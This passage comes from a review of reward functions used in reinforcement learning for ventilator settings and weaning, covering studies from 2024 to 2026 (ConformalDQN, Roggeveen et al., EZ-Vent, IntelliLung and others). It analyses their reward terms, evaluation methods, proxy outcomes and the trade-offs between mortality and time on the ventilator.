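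The disagreement does show that a survival reward leaves much undecided. If PEEP levels of 5 and 8 differ only slightly in mortality, the records cannot show which is better, and the choice depends on the learning method. A conservative method will tend to choose the most common setting, while an unconstrained one will choose the setting with the highest estimated value, which may be highest only by chance.

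### The reward in later work

Eghbali and colleagues let Double DQN learn its Q-values as usual and restricted its choices afterwards, instead of using a penalty as DeepVent did. A second network estimated how likely doctors were to choose each combination of settings. The team used 2,927 patients, kept aside for this purpose, to set a probability threshold that the doctors' actual choice would meet about 85% of the time. Their program, ConformalDQN, then picked the combination with the highest Q-value among those that met the threshold.

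The threshold can be changed after training, so a hospital could decide, without altering the reward, how far the program may depart from common practice. As printed, however, the rule lets the program choose the highest Q-value among all 343 combinations if none passes the threshold. That would happen when the second network spreads its probability thinly over many combinations, as it might for unusual patients, who most need the restriction.

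ConformalDQN scored 0.639 by fitted Q evaluation, compared with 0.581 for DeepVent's method and 0.491 for the physicians. Eghbali and colleagues converted these scores to survival rates of 83.9%, 81.7% and 74.9%. Their intermediate reward has an extra weight, λ, which sets how much the severity score counts relative to survival, but they do not report its value.

Their results are also a partial replication of DeepVent. Its advantage over physicians was 0.24 in the original study and 0.09 here, with nearly the same reward, the same kind of evaluation and a newer version of the database. Shorter training, or changes in patients and doctors since the earlier records, may account for some of the drop. The drop of 0.15 is about ten times the 0.014 that the severity score had added.

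## 2024: gas exchange, guidelines and testing a policy under other rewards

DeepVent's severity score left out oxygen, although supplying it is one of a ventilator's main jobs. Roggeveen and colleagues based the hourly part of their reward on it. They used 1,118 admissions of patients with Covid-19, averaging 12.8 days, from a database covering 25 Dutch intensive-care units. Every hour, their program chose a range of PEEP and a range of FiO2, or no ventilation. They then scored each policy under several versions of the reward, including versions it had not been trained on.

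### Points for gas exchange

The hourly reward uses two measures of how well gas passes between the lungs and the blood. The P/F ratio is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by FiO2. A healthy person breathing room air has a ratio of about 450 (95 mmHg / 0.21), while a patient who needs 50% oxygen to reach 75 mmHg has a ratio of 150. Dead space is the part of each breath that removes no carbon dioxide. The team estimated it from the difference between carbon dioxide in arterial blood and in exhaled air.

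The study's appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, lists the points. The last column of this table shows what the points would be if the program calculated each change by subtracting the new value from the old one.

| Condition in a given hour | As printed | With changes reversed |
|---|---|---|
| P/F ratio above 300 | +3 | +3 |
| P/F ratio below 300, up by more than 20% | −1 | +1 |
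| P/F ratio below 300, down by more than 20% | +1 | −1 |
| On the ventilator, dead space up to 3 mL/kg, up by more than 20% | +1 | −1 |
| On the ventilator, dead space up to 3 mL/kg, down by more than 20% | −1 | +1 |
| On the ventilator, dead space above 3 mL/kg, no change | −2 | −2 |

For a ventilated patient, a stable P/F ratio also seems to earn +1 between 150 and 300 and −1 below 150, although the inequality is misprinted. Four lines of the table, as printed, favor patients who are getting worse. Reversing the changes corrects all four, so the program may well have been right and the appendix unclear. The code is available only on request.

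Under both readings, the reward still has the problem that it deducts 2 points an hour when a patient's dead space is stuck above 3 mL/kg but deducts nothing if it rises further.

The program also controls FiO2, the denominator of the P/F ratio. The team carried old measurements forward, so lowering FiO2 could have increased the reward without a new blood sample, depending on how they calculated the ratio. For example, a patient whose last sample showed an oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg at an FiO2 of 0.5 had a ratio of 160. If the program then lowered FiO2 to 0.4, dividing the old oxygen pressure by the new FiO2 would give 200. DeepVent's designers had dropped FiO2 from their severity score to avoid this kind of distortion.

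### Length of stay in place of quality of life

The terminal reward covers death, the speed of discharge and where the patient goes afterwards. These are the points for death and for leaving intensive care alive:

| | Within 3 days | 3–7 days | 7–14 days | 14–28 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | −300 | −200 | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Death later in the hospital stay | −300 | −150 | −50 | −10 | – |
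| Leaving intensive care alive | +150 | +100 | +50 | +50 | – |

A survivor who goes home earns another 150 points. One who came from home but leaves for a nursing home or rehabilitation center earns 50, and one who came from such a place and returns to one earns 10.

Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to improve patients' quality of life, but they had too little information about what happened after discharge, so they used length of stay in intensive care as a substitute. This is somewhat reasonable, since long stays do harm that VentAI's survival reward did not account for.

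For ventilated patients, though, it is a poor substitute. A day spent awake and off the ventilator, waiting for a ward bed, counts the same as a day under deep sedation. The reward is 50 points whether a patient leaves on day 8 or day 27, even though the extra 19 days could include pneumonia and delirium. Patients who arrive less ill also leave sooner whatever their ventilator settings, so a high reward can reflect mild disease rather than good treatment. Two patients who go home on day 10 receive the same reward even if one of them can no longer dress without help.

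Worse, the points for destination make saving a nursing-home resident's life count about half as much, against the hourly points for oxygen and dead space, as saving someone who would go home. If a patient would either die in intensive care on day 10 or leave it alive that day, the difference between the two outcomes is 300 points for someone who would go home and 160 for a resident who would return to the nursing home. The team may have meant only to reward regaining independence, but a resident who makes a full recovery can't earn that bonus.

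The hourly reward also discourages early discharge. It gives 3 points for a P/F ratio above 300 whether or not the patient is on the ventilator, and the records cover the whole stay in intensive care. Before discounting, one more day there can therefore add 72 points for a recovered patient, while the delay lowers the terminal reward by at most 50.

### Six weightings of the same reward

That last result depends on a weight, w, by which the team multiplied the hourly part of the reward:

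total reward = w × hourly points + terminal points

They did not know the right value, so they trained models with w set to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. To offset the largest penalty for death, a patient needs 400 hours with a P/F ratio above 300 when w is 0.25, and 12.5 hours when it is 8. The extra day in intensive care always brings a net gain in reward when w is 1 or more. When w is 0.25 or 0.5, the extra day brings a net loss if it delays discharge past one of the cut-offs that cost 50 points.

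The team trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, or 138,240 in total. They first estimated how each policy compared with the physicians, using an off-policy method that combines importance sampling with a learned model, and 17,182 policies (12%) did well. They then scored these policies under the five weightings not used in training, a step they call cross off-policy evaluation. Only 9,635 passed, and the other 44% failed.

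A little algebra shows what the test can detect. Suppose a policy beats the physicians by H hourly points and by T terminal points. Its total advantage is

w × H + T

If the policy improves blood gases but leads to more deaths or longer stays, H might be +40 and T −20. At w = 8, the policy would look excellent, scoring 300 points above the physicians. At w = 0.25, it would score 10 points below them. Cross-evaluation reveals this trade-off, which a single score would hide.

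The advantage is linear in w, so a policy that beats the physicians at both 0.25 and 8 must also beat them at every value in between. With a plain importance-sampling estimate, the six weightings therefore give no more information than two would. The estimate from the team's combined method may not be exactly linear, because the method can mix its two components differently for each reward.

All six versions have the same terms, and w changes only the balance between the hourly and terminal points. The penalty for a death in the first three days is always twice the reward for an early discharge. The nursing-home resident's survival is always rewarded less. None of the versions has a term for pain, sedation or lung injury, so a policy could do badly on all three and still pass. A sign error in the oxygen points would also appear in every version. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that each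 part of the reward has to reflect a desirable outcome by itself.

The extra scores also provide little protection against chance. The test set had about 335 admissions, very few for choosing among 138,240 policies. Importance-sampling weights do not depend on the reward, so if a policy looks good because three patients happened to survive, the same three will dominate its score under every reward weighting.

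The team interpret the failures as possible overfitting or a lack of generalisability, but some may be neither. Training with w = 8 puts heavy weight on blood gases, and a unit with the same priorities would have little reason to care that the resulting policy does worse at w = 0.25. Even so, the 44% figure is good evidence that the balance between short-term and long-term goals affects which policies appear to beat physicians.

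One model ranked in the top tenth and had positive results under every weighting, but the team found a problem when they looked at its policies. The model gave unusually low Q-values to a PEEP of 10 to 14 cmH2O with an FiO2 of 80 to 100%, so its policies would rarely recommend that combination. The team thought this bias could rule the model out for clinical use.

### One step at a time

Each model produced two policies. One always picked the action with the highest Q-value. The other could change PEEP or FiO2 by only one range at a time, and could recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. If a patient was off the ventilator, it could recommend any action.

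This restriction prevents the abrupt changes that VentAI's reward allowed, without anyone having to choose a penalty for them. It also slows the response to an emergency. With ranges of about 20 percentage points and hourly decisions, the policy needs three hours to go from the lowest FiO2 range to the highest. Doctors would make that change at once if a patient's oxygen level collapsed. For this reason, Roggeveen and colleagues accept that doctors' decisions can sometimes be better than those of the restricted policy.

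The team applied the limit after training, so it had calculated the Q-values as if the program could jump to any setting in the next hour. A decision's Q-value could therefore be too high if it depended on a later move that the limit would forbid.

### A guideline as a filter and as a bonus

In *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by adding rules from a guideline for protecting the lungs. They kept VentAI's survival reward, 650 patient states and 343 combinations of settings. The study is also a chapter of den Hengst's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Behave* (2023), which gives the rules and results in detail.

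The guideline comes from one of the trials of smaller breaths. The team and its medical advisers translated it into two kinds of rule. They used the rules about settings to filter the combinations of tidal volume, FiO2 and PEEP. Tidal volume could be at most 8.5 mL/kg, which is looser than the guideline's starting value of 6, and each range of FiO2 had its own permitted range of PEEP. For example, an FiO2 of 0.5 to 0.7 could go with a PEEP of 8 to 10 cmH2O. The filter left the same 72 of the 343 combinations for every patient.

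The reward included a bonus for meeting rules about the patient's condition, because a program cannot directly set a patient's oxygen saturation, and many patients fail to meet such rules before treatment starts. The four rules were an SpO2 of at least 88%, an arterial pH between 7.2 and 7.5, a respiratory rate of no more than 35 breaths a minute, and a plateau pressure of no more than 30 cmH2O.

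The team tried the filter in two places. The simpler version trains the program as usual and then removes the forbidden actions. The other applies the filter during training, so that the "max" in the Q-learning update covers only permitted actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best action at the next decision is a forbidden setting with a Q-value of 90, and the best permitted one has a Q-value of 70. The simpler version uses the 90 to update the value of the current action, even though the program won't be allowed to choose that setting, while the other version uses the 70.

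Only the filter inside the learning process made the policy fully compliant with the guideline. In some patient states the simpler version had no permitted action available, so it copied what clinicians usually did, whether or not that followed the guideline. Fitted Q evaluation estimated better survival with the filter inside the learning process than with the simpler version. Both estimates were slightly worse than for the program with no filter and better than for the clinicians.

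The estimated survival benefit is weak evidence. For the policies that always chose the highest Q-value, the effective sample size for importance sampling was close to zero, so the estimate came entirely from fitted Q evaluation. Stochastic policies could be checked by importance sampling, and they did about as well as the clinicians.

The effect on the recommended settings is much clearer. The thesis plots 28,261 test decisions, sorting tidal volume into seven categories, of which the filter permits the lowest four. These shares come from adding up the plotted counts:

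| | Clinicians | Program without filter | Program with filter inside learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume in the three forbidden categories | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| Tidal volume in the highest permitted category | 48% | 22% | 39% |
| PEEP and FiO2 in a forbidden combination | 34% | 29% | 0% |

The net effect was that nearly all the forbidden breaths moved to the category just below the limit. The reward was still based only on survival, so it provided no separate incentive to go lower. If the categories were the same as VentAI's, the highest permitted one ran from 7.5 to 10 mL/kg, and a policy could comply fully while still recommending breaths well above the stated limit of 8.5 mL/kg.

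The bonus, by contrast, did not help. The team calculated the share of the four conditions that a patient met, multiplied it by a constant c, and used the result as the potential in a potential-based bonus. Such a bonus should leave the best policy unchanged, so at most it could have helped the program learn faster. The program had little to learn from it anyway, because patients already met 97.8% of the conditions on average. Larger values of c generally lowered the estimated return, which fell sharply at c = 6.

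Den Hengst attributes this drop to the size of the bonus, saying it could reach 6 × 20 = 120 points over a record of 20 steps, more than the 100 for survival. But under the printed formula, each step's bonus subtracts the previous potential, so without discounting, a whole record's bonuses would add up to between −6 and 0. Either the program used a different formula or the drop has another cause. One possible cause is that the bonus shifts the Q-values of actions that appear in the records but leaves untried actions at their starting values in the table, which can change how the actions rank.

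### EZ-Vent: target ranges and larger breaths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) went back to putting clinical targets in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* describes their program, EZ-Vent, which they trained on the first 48 hours of ventilation of 21,595 patients from eICU and tested on 5,105 from MIMIC-IV. It chose among 18 combinations of low, medium and high PEEP, FiO2 and tidal volume, and considered only those that physicians were reasonably likely to use. The reward has three parts:

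- +a if the patient survives to hospital discharge, −a/2 if not
- +b at each step with mean arterial pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg, −b/2 otherwise
- +c at each step with SpO2 between 94 and 98%, −c/2 otherwise

The team tuned a, b and c during training but did not report their final values, so readers cannot work out how many hours of normal oxygen earn the same reward as a patient's survival. The range for arterial pressure is also so narrow that 85 mmHg, which is healthy for most people, gets the same penalty as 45 mmHg.

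Step length also affects the total penalty. Steps normally lasted four hours, but the team shortened them, to no less than an hour, when SpO2 fell below 90% or the blood gases became abnormal. Rewards are given per step, so four hours of low oxygen could bring a penalty of c/2 for one patient and four times that for another whose record was divided into more steps. This puts extra weight on unstable periods, perhaps sensibly, though Liu and colleagues present the shorter steps only as a way to capture changes in treatment.

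| | Physicians, eICU | EZ-Vent, eICU | Physicians, MIMIC-IV | EZ-Vent, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hospital mortality | 14.3% | 12.1% | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| Time with SpO2 in range | 47.8% | 58.7% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| Time with arterial pressure in range | 28.2% | 31.1% | 37.1% | 41.2% |

These gains are more believable than VentAI's because they are smaller, but the eICU baseline has a similar fault. The paper gives the physicians' mortality there as 14.3%, while 18.2% of the patients in the dataset died. This 3.9-percentage-point gap is larger than the estimated benefit of 2.2 points. A policy that chose settings at random also beat the physicians in eICU on both SpO2 and arterial pressure, which suggests the evaluation does not separate good policies from bad ones very well.

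EZ-Vent recommended lower PEEP, less oxygen and larger breaths than physicians used. Liu and colleagues suggest that high PEEP with small breaths may not suit every ventilated patient. The reward could also have produced this pattern. It scores arterial pressure at every step, and high PEEP can lower that pressure. Large breaths injure the lungs slowly, and the reward counts that injury only if it lowers SpO2 or arterial pressure or causes death.

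### Oxygen against aggressive settings

The reward in the matching-based study by Lee and colleagues, described earlier with VentAI, adds the rise in SpO2 and subtracts α for a large tidal volume and β for a high FiO2. The team tried values between about 0.19 and 3 and chose α = 0.375 and β = 0.75. Under this reward, four hours of high FiO2 are therefore worth recommending if they raise SpO2 by more than 0.75 percentage points, leaving aside later effects.

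The SpO2 term ignores any step that starts or ends at 95% or higher. As printed, a fall from 96 to 88% carries no penalty, and a partial recovery to 94% then adds 6 points to the reward. The program would score higher by letting a patient deteriorate and then rescuing her than by keeping her stable. Penalizing any fall that ends below 95% would fix this.

Lee and colleagues trained the same learning methods with and without the two penalties, so their study shows the effect of a reward term more directly than most. One method was the conservative neural network that DeepVent also used, and the other learned a decision tree, which clinicians can read as a short list of rules. The outcomes are predictions from the matching method.

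| Policy | Steps with large breaths | Steps with high FiO2 | Records ending with SpO2 of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 24.2% | 25.6% | 98.1% |
| Neural network, no penalties | 15.6% | 37.7% | 99.0% |
| Neural network, with penalties | 0.8% | 11.8% | 99.9% |
| Five-level tree, no penalties | 0.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Five-level tree, with penalties | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

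The tree assigned high oxygen to nearly every patient without a penalty and to none with one. The exact size of the penalty probably mattered little for most patients. Only 13% started with an SpO2 of 95% or below, and for the others more oxygen added no reward, so even a tiny penalty would have made high oxygen the worse choice.

For the few patients who remained short of oxygen, with a final SpO2 below 95%, the team report that SpO2 fell by an average of 1.87 points under the penalized five-level tree and rose by 0.63 under the penalized network. They interpret this as a drawback of a policy that avoids aggressive settings altogether. But in a test set of about 2,150 records, these averages cover roughly six patients for the tree and three for the network, too few to show which policy is better for very ill patients.

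### Penalties and hard limits

A program penalized for breaking a rule will still break it whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. For example, if a patient with an SpO2 of 84% would reach 88% on high oxygen, Lee and colleagues' reward adds 4 points for the improvement and subtracts 0.75 for the high oxygen, so the program recommends it. A hard limit on FiO2 would leave her at 84%.

The same flexibility makes a penalty vulnerable to errors. If a few chance good outcomes in the records lead the program to overestimate the benefit of large breaths by half a point, a penalty of 0.375 will not stop it from choosing them, but a limit will, however wrong the Q-values are. A penalty also has to be readjusted whenever the rest of the reward changes. In Roggeveen and colleagues' reward, a fixed penalty for high FiO2 would have been 32 times as large relative to the hourly points at w = 0.25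 as at w = 8.

Limits need no such tuning, but they have to be right for every patient they cover. Den Hengst and colleagues' method allows rules that depend on the patient's condition, such as permitting high oxygen only when SpO2 is low. The rules they tested instead applied the same limits to everyone on a ventilator, even though those limits came from a guideline written for severe lung failure. A limit also doesn't rank the settings it allows, which is why so many of the filtered program's breaths ended up just under the ceiling.

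The penalized tree never recommended high oxygen, so in practice its penalties had the same effect as a ban. The penalties were finite, and in principle the benefit to a patient with very low oxygen could have outweighed them. But the tree sorted patients into at most 32 groups, each with a single recommendation, and apparently no group contained enough such patients to make high oxygen worthwhile.

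Tidal volume seems to call for both a ceiling and a penalty for approaching it. Hardly any patient needs breaths of 15 mL/kg, so a ceiling there would rarely rule out a useful setting, while the choice between 6 and 9 mL/kg involves a trade-off between lung injury and carbon dioxide buildup. None of the four studies combined the two.

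## 2025–2026: ventilator-free days and outcomes chosen with clinicians and patients

The 2024 studies changed which settings a program could recommend, but most still used survival as the main outcome. The IntelliLung project, an EU-funded collaboration between hospitals and computer scientists, replaced survival with a measure taken from clinical trials. Yousuf and colleagues described the reward in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) and published a revised version in March 2026.

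The measure is ventilator-free days, usually counted over 28 days. A survivor who comes off the ventilator for good after 6 days has 22 ventilator-free days. Patients who die within the 28 days, or who spend all of them on the ventilator, have zero. The trial protocol *Preventive nebulization of mucolytic agents and bronchodilating drugs* gives a typical definition of this kind.

### IntelliLung's reward

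The team combined records from MIMIC-IV, eICU and a European database, HiRID, covering 12,572 patients and 1.25 million hours of ventilation. Every hour the program chose six settings: ventilation mode, breathing rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and FiO2. Its hourly reward is a sum of three terms:

- points for each of seven measurements in its safe range
- −1 for the hour on the ventilator
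- a weight, w, times the patient's ventilator-free days

The cases in the 2025 formula for ventilator-free days overlap as printed. An online summary of the 2026 version gives a simpler formula with a 30-day window:

ventilator-free days = alive × max(0, min(day of reintubation, 30) − days on the ventilator)

Here "alive" is 1 for survivors and 0 for patients who die. According to the same summary, specialists from several hospitals chose the seven measurements and their weights in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds to work towards agreement. The measurements are arterial pH, carbon dioxide, mean arterial pressure, heart rate and three measures of oxygen in the blood. Low oxygen therefore counts three times unless the weights allow for the overlap. None of the measurements tracks strain on the lungs, so large breaths lower the reward only if they worsen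 one of these measurements, prolong ventilation or contribute to a death.

The clinicians' survey did not establish how much a ventilator-free day should count against an hour outside the safe ranges, so the team compared candidate rewards by the correlations of their Q-values with ventilator-free days and with the safe-range points. For each candidate, they found which correlation fell further short of the ideal, then chose the candidate for which that shortfall was smallest, which gave w = 0.5. This keeps either goal from dominating the other, but it assumes that a loss of 0.1 matters equally in either correlation, and a clinician might disagree.

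### Paying for the outcome every hour

The team included the ventilator-free-days term in the reward at every hour, so that even the reward for the first decision reflects the eventual outcome. They had considered giving the term only once, at the end of the record, but the safe ranges then hardly mattered if its weight was high, and if its weight was low, discounting left too little of the final reward to influence early decisions.

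Yousuf and colleagues note that repeating a final reward at every step normally encourages long episodes, but argue that theirs avoids this because ventilator-free days fall to zero by the end of the window. Their reward still favors longer ventilation at first, because a survivor ventilated for d days collects a total proportional to d × (30 − d), which rises until day 15. With the team's discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per hour, the total peaks at about day 8.

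The hourly −1 works against this. The clinicians' policy has an average value of −8.83, so more hours of ventilation probably lower the total for a typical patient. But if a patient stays in every safe range, the 1 point earned each hour cancels the −1. Only the reward for ventilator-free days is left, and after discounting it adds up to 17% more over eight days of ventilation than over four. The program cannot recommend extubation, but it could still learn to prefer settings that are followed by longer ventilation in such patients.

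### Against a survival reward

The 2025 comparison used a conservative method similar to DeepVent's and a survival reward of ±100. The team calculated how each recorded episode's average Q-value correlated with the episode's safe-range points and length. Ideally, the correlation would be strongly positive for the points and strongly negative for length.

| Reward | Correlation with safe-range points | Correlation with episode length |
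|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days and safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Survival only | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Survival and safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

The new reward preserved the influence of the safe ranges. Part of the contrast with the survival reward comes from scale, because a final reward of ±100 can easily outweigh a few points an hour. A smaller survival reward might have left the ranges more influence. The summary of the 2026 version describes a fairer test, in which the team varied the weight on survival. Q-values matched ventilator-free days well only at a weight of 100, where their correlation with safe-range points was 0.13.

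The last column is weaker evidence. Counting ventilator-free days in the reward produced almost the same correlation between Q-values and episode length as rewarding survival alone. Under a survival reward, long episodes probably have low Q-values because sicker patients stay longer and the final reward is further away.

These correlations also describe Q-values on recorded episodes, so they can show that a reward term still has an effect after training, but not that patients would spend more time in the safe ranges if doctors followed the policy.

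### Higher scores, less familiar settings

The team trained three policies and scored them with a version of fitted Q evaluation. They also measured how closely each policy's settings matched what clinicians had done for similar patients, with higher figures meaning a closer match.

| Policy | Closeness to recorded practice | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | −8.83 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |
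| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |

All three policies scored above the clinicians, but the scores rose as the settings became less familiar, and fitted Q evaluation tends to overestimate the value of unfamiliar settings. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge this risk and think clinicians would be most likely to adopt HybridIQL, the policy closest to their own practice. The scores have no direct clinical meaning, since a gain of two points could come from less time on the ventilator, more time in the safe ranges or better survival.

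The closeness measure also reveals a weakness in the bar charts that many of these studies use to show that a policy is reasonable. A policy can use the right number of small breaths overall but give them to the wrong patients. Clinicians and the learned policies chose each range of tidal volume about equally often, but closeness for tidal volume alone was −11.77 for HybridIQL and −167.77 for HybridEDAC.

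### The trade inside a ventilator-free day

Ventilator-free days combine two outcomes without an explicit weight, but the weight is there. If a share m of patients die and every survivor spends d days on the ventilator, the average over 28 days is

mean ventilator-free days = (1 − m) × (28 − d)

Under one hypothetical policy, 20% of patients die and survivors spend 6 days on the ventilator, while under another, 22% die and survivors spend 5 days on it.

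first policy: 0.80 × 22 = 17.60

second policy: 0.78 × 23 = 17.94

The second policy scores higher although 20 more patients in every 1,000 die. At the first policy's figures, a death removes the 22 ventilator-free days a survivor would have had, and getting 22 survivors off the ventilator one day earlier offsets that loss. If all survivors came off the ventilator a day earlier, mortality could rise from 20% to almost 23.5% before the average number of ventilator-free days fell.

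The length of the window sets this exchange rate between ventilator days and lives, though nobody would choose a window on that basis. Over 60 days the first policy scores higher, 43.2 to 42.9, and the order reverses at 45 days. IntelliLung's 30-day window gives the same order as 28 days.

The cut-off has a harsher effect on patients who recover slowly. A patient who survives after five weeks on the ventilator scores zero ventilator-free days, the same as if she had died, so a program trained on that term alone would gain no reward by saving her. VentAI's reward would have given her the full +100.

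### How trials count and analyse them

Trial researchers have argued over ventilator-free days for years, and Yehya and colleagues published a reappraisal of the measure in 2019. One difficulty is that trials count reintubated patients differently. For example, a patient might enter a trial on the day her ventilation starts. Her doctors might extubate her after 6 days, reintubate her after 10 and extubate her for good after 12.

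Suppose a patient spends 4 days off the ventilator, is reintubated, and later has 16 days free of ventilation. *Hydroxymethylglutaryl-CoA reductase inhibition with simvastatin in Acute lung injury* counts only the days after the last period of ventilation, which gives her 16. *Effects of mechanical insufflation-exsufflation on ventilator-free days in intensive care unit subjects*, a trial of a device that helps patients clear their airways, also counts the days before reintubation, for a total of 20. IntelliLung's simplified formula gives only the first 4 days, if it measures both times from the start of ventilation. If she had been reintubated after one day, the first episode would have counted as 1 day, barely better than death. The simplified formula therefore penalizes reintubation heavily, even though it has no separate term for it.

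Ventilator-free days are also difficult to analyse because the count is zero for some patients and anywhere up to 28 for the rest. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* (Verghis, McDowell and colleagues, 2023) used a hurdle model, which estimates the chance of having any ventilator-free days separately from the number of days among patients who have some. *Exploration of alive-and-ventilator free days as an outcome measure for clinical trials* (Moskowitz, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to compare ways of defining and analysing the outcome for patients after cardiac arrest.

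Other researchers follow patients over time and treat death as a competing event because it rules out a later successful extubation. *Design and Rationale of the Sevoflurane for Sedation* describes a trial that takes this approach to ventilator-free days. *Early antibiotic therapy is associated with a lower probability of successful liberation*, a study of patients with chronic lung disease, used the probability of coming off the ventilator as its main outcome and ventilator-free days as a secondary one.

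For the two policies above, a curve of the percentage of patients off the ventilator would show the second policy reaching 78% on day 5 and the first overtaking it on day 6, at 80%. A hurdle model would give the same percentages, along with the survivors' ventilator-free days, 22 under the first policy and 23 under the second. Both methods show the second policy's extra deaths, so a reader can decide whether the shorter ventilation justifies them.

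Most trials that use ventilator-free days also report mortality, but a learning program only maximises the average number of ventilator-free days, with no separate check on mortality. One remedy would be to minimise ventilator time only among policies whose mortality is no higher than under the clinicians' care. This requires a trustworthy estimate of mortality, and the baselines for VentAI and EZ-Vent were off by more than the two-percentage-point difference in this example.

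### What patients, families and clinicians would measure

Trials of ventilation also differ in which outcomes they report. Blackwood, Ringrow and colleagues (2015), in *The COVenT study*, had reviewed 66 trials and found wide variation in the outcomes and their definitions, especially in when ventilation was taken to start and end. They set out to agree on a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial designed to change the duration of ventilation should report. *Core Outcomes in Ventilation Trials (COVenT)* (Blackwood, Ringrow and colleagues, 2015) describes their plan to reach agreement through a Delphi survey.

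In 2019, the team published the final set of six outcomes agreed by patients, families and clinicians: mortality, duration of ventilation, extubation, reintubation, length of stay and health-related quality of life. This table compares the set with the main rewards for weaning and ventilator settings, counting only outcomes that the reward scores directly.

| Reward | Mortality | Duration of ventilation | Extubation | Reintubation | Length of stay | Quality of life |
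|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, 2017 | – | Intended | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Prasad and colleagues, 2020 | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Peine and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepVent, 2022 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Roggeveen and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| den Hengst and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 (matching study) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
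| Yousuf and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |

"Intended" marks the 2017 reward's term for time on the ventilator, which the paper prints with the opposite sign from the one intended. IntelliLung's reward covers three of the six outcomes, as many as the 2017 reward was meant to cover, and is the only one here that combines mortality with the duration of ventilation. No reward covers quality of life, although Roggeveen and colleagues used length of stay as a proxy.

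That omission matters because survey respondents rate life after intensive care among the most important outcomes. For *PRACTICE*, a core outcome set for trials of rehabilitation after critical illness, 300 people completed the second round. All 19 patients and caregivers, all 55 researchers and 225 of the 226 clinicians rated physical function as critically important. The group also agreed on survival, activities of daily living and quality of life.

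*Core outcome measures for clinical effectiveness trials of nutritional and metabolic interventions* draws on 213 participants, including 41 patients and caregivers. It lists survival and physical function as essential outcomes at both 30 and 90 days, infection at 30 days, and activities of daily living at 90 days.

Patients and clinicians therefore hardly differ, at least on physical function. There is a larger difference between what both groups value and what the rewards measure. However, the evidence on patients' views is limited. Patients and their caregivers made up only 6% of the *PRACTICE* panel, and such panels can include only people who survived or who cared for a patient.

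A core outcome set also doesn't specify how to weigh its outcomes against each other. People can agree that survival and physical function are both critical but disagree about how much extra risk of death a better chance of walking again would justify. To turn the six outcomes into a reward, someone would have to ask patients about these trade-offs, and their answers would probably vary widely.

### Leaving the weights open

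One way to handle such variation is to learn several policies and let people choose between them later. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) applies this idea to survival and length of stay. The methods search for the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Both policies in the ventilator-free-days example could lie on it, since one has fewer deaths and the other shorter ventilation. A clinician would state her priorities when using the program, which would then follow the policy that fits them.

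The frontier makes the value judgement explicit, so a unit can discuss it with patients, but it does not improve the estimates. If the records do not contain enough information to distinguish 20% mortality from 22%, the frontier may show differences that do not exist.

*VentAgent* (2026) uses three separate rewards for simulated patients with severe lung failure: one for oxygenation, one for acid-base balance and one for strain on the lungs. The third penalises driving pressure, plateau pressure and mechanical power, the energy that the ventilator delivers to the lungs per minute, so it is a much closer proxy for lung injury than IntelliLung's seven ranges. Fixed weights still determine how much driving pressure counts relative to mechanical power within the third reward.

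*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) proposes using a contextual bandit to learn the preferences of the system's users. A contextual bandit uses feedback on single choices to learn which option to choose in a given situation. This feedback is easy to collect at the bedside, but a doctor who prefers one PEEP setting to another cannot yet know whether it will shorten ventilation.

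Xu and colleagues had language models write the reward instead of consulting clinicians or patients. Their sample code for ventilator settings has two problems that a clinician reading it would probably catch. It includes a sedation target of about −2 on the RASS scale, although the program controls only PEEP, FiO2 and tidal volume, not sedative doses. A comment in the code also gives the normal range of carbon dioxide as 35 to 45 mmHg but describes lower values as better. If the formula follows the comment, it favors larger breaths even in patients whose carbon dioxide is already normal.

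### Tests on patients

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have treated intensive-care patients on the advice of a learned ventilation policy. IntelliLung has come closest. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 530 patients in Germany, Spain and Poland that began recruiting in May 2025 and should finish at the end of 2027. The program receives live data and produces recommendations, but the clinicians never see them.

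The main outcome is agreement, the share of time during which the clinicians' PEEP, FiO2, breathing rate, and tidal volume or inspiratory pressure lie within the recommended ranges. Theilen and colleagues set no threshold for success and describe agreement only as a reference point, since clinicians may be wrong. Agreement could also be high for trivial reasons. For example, PEEP averaged 6.6 cmH2O in the training data, so a program that recommended 4 to 8 cmH2O for everyone would match the clinicians' PEEP much of the time.

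The team will also compare mortality and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement. They rightly call this analysis exploratory, because it has the same flaw as the 2017 weaning comparison.

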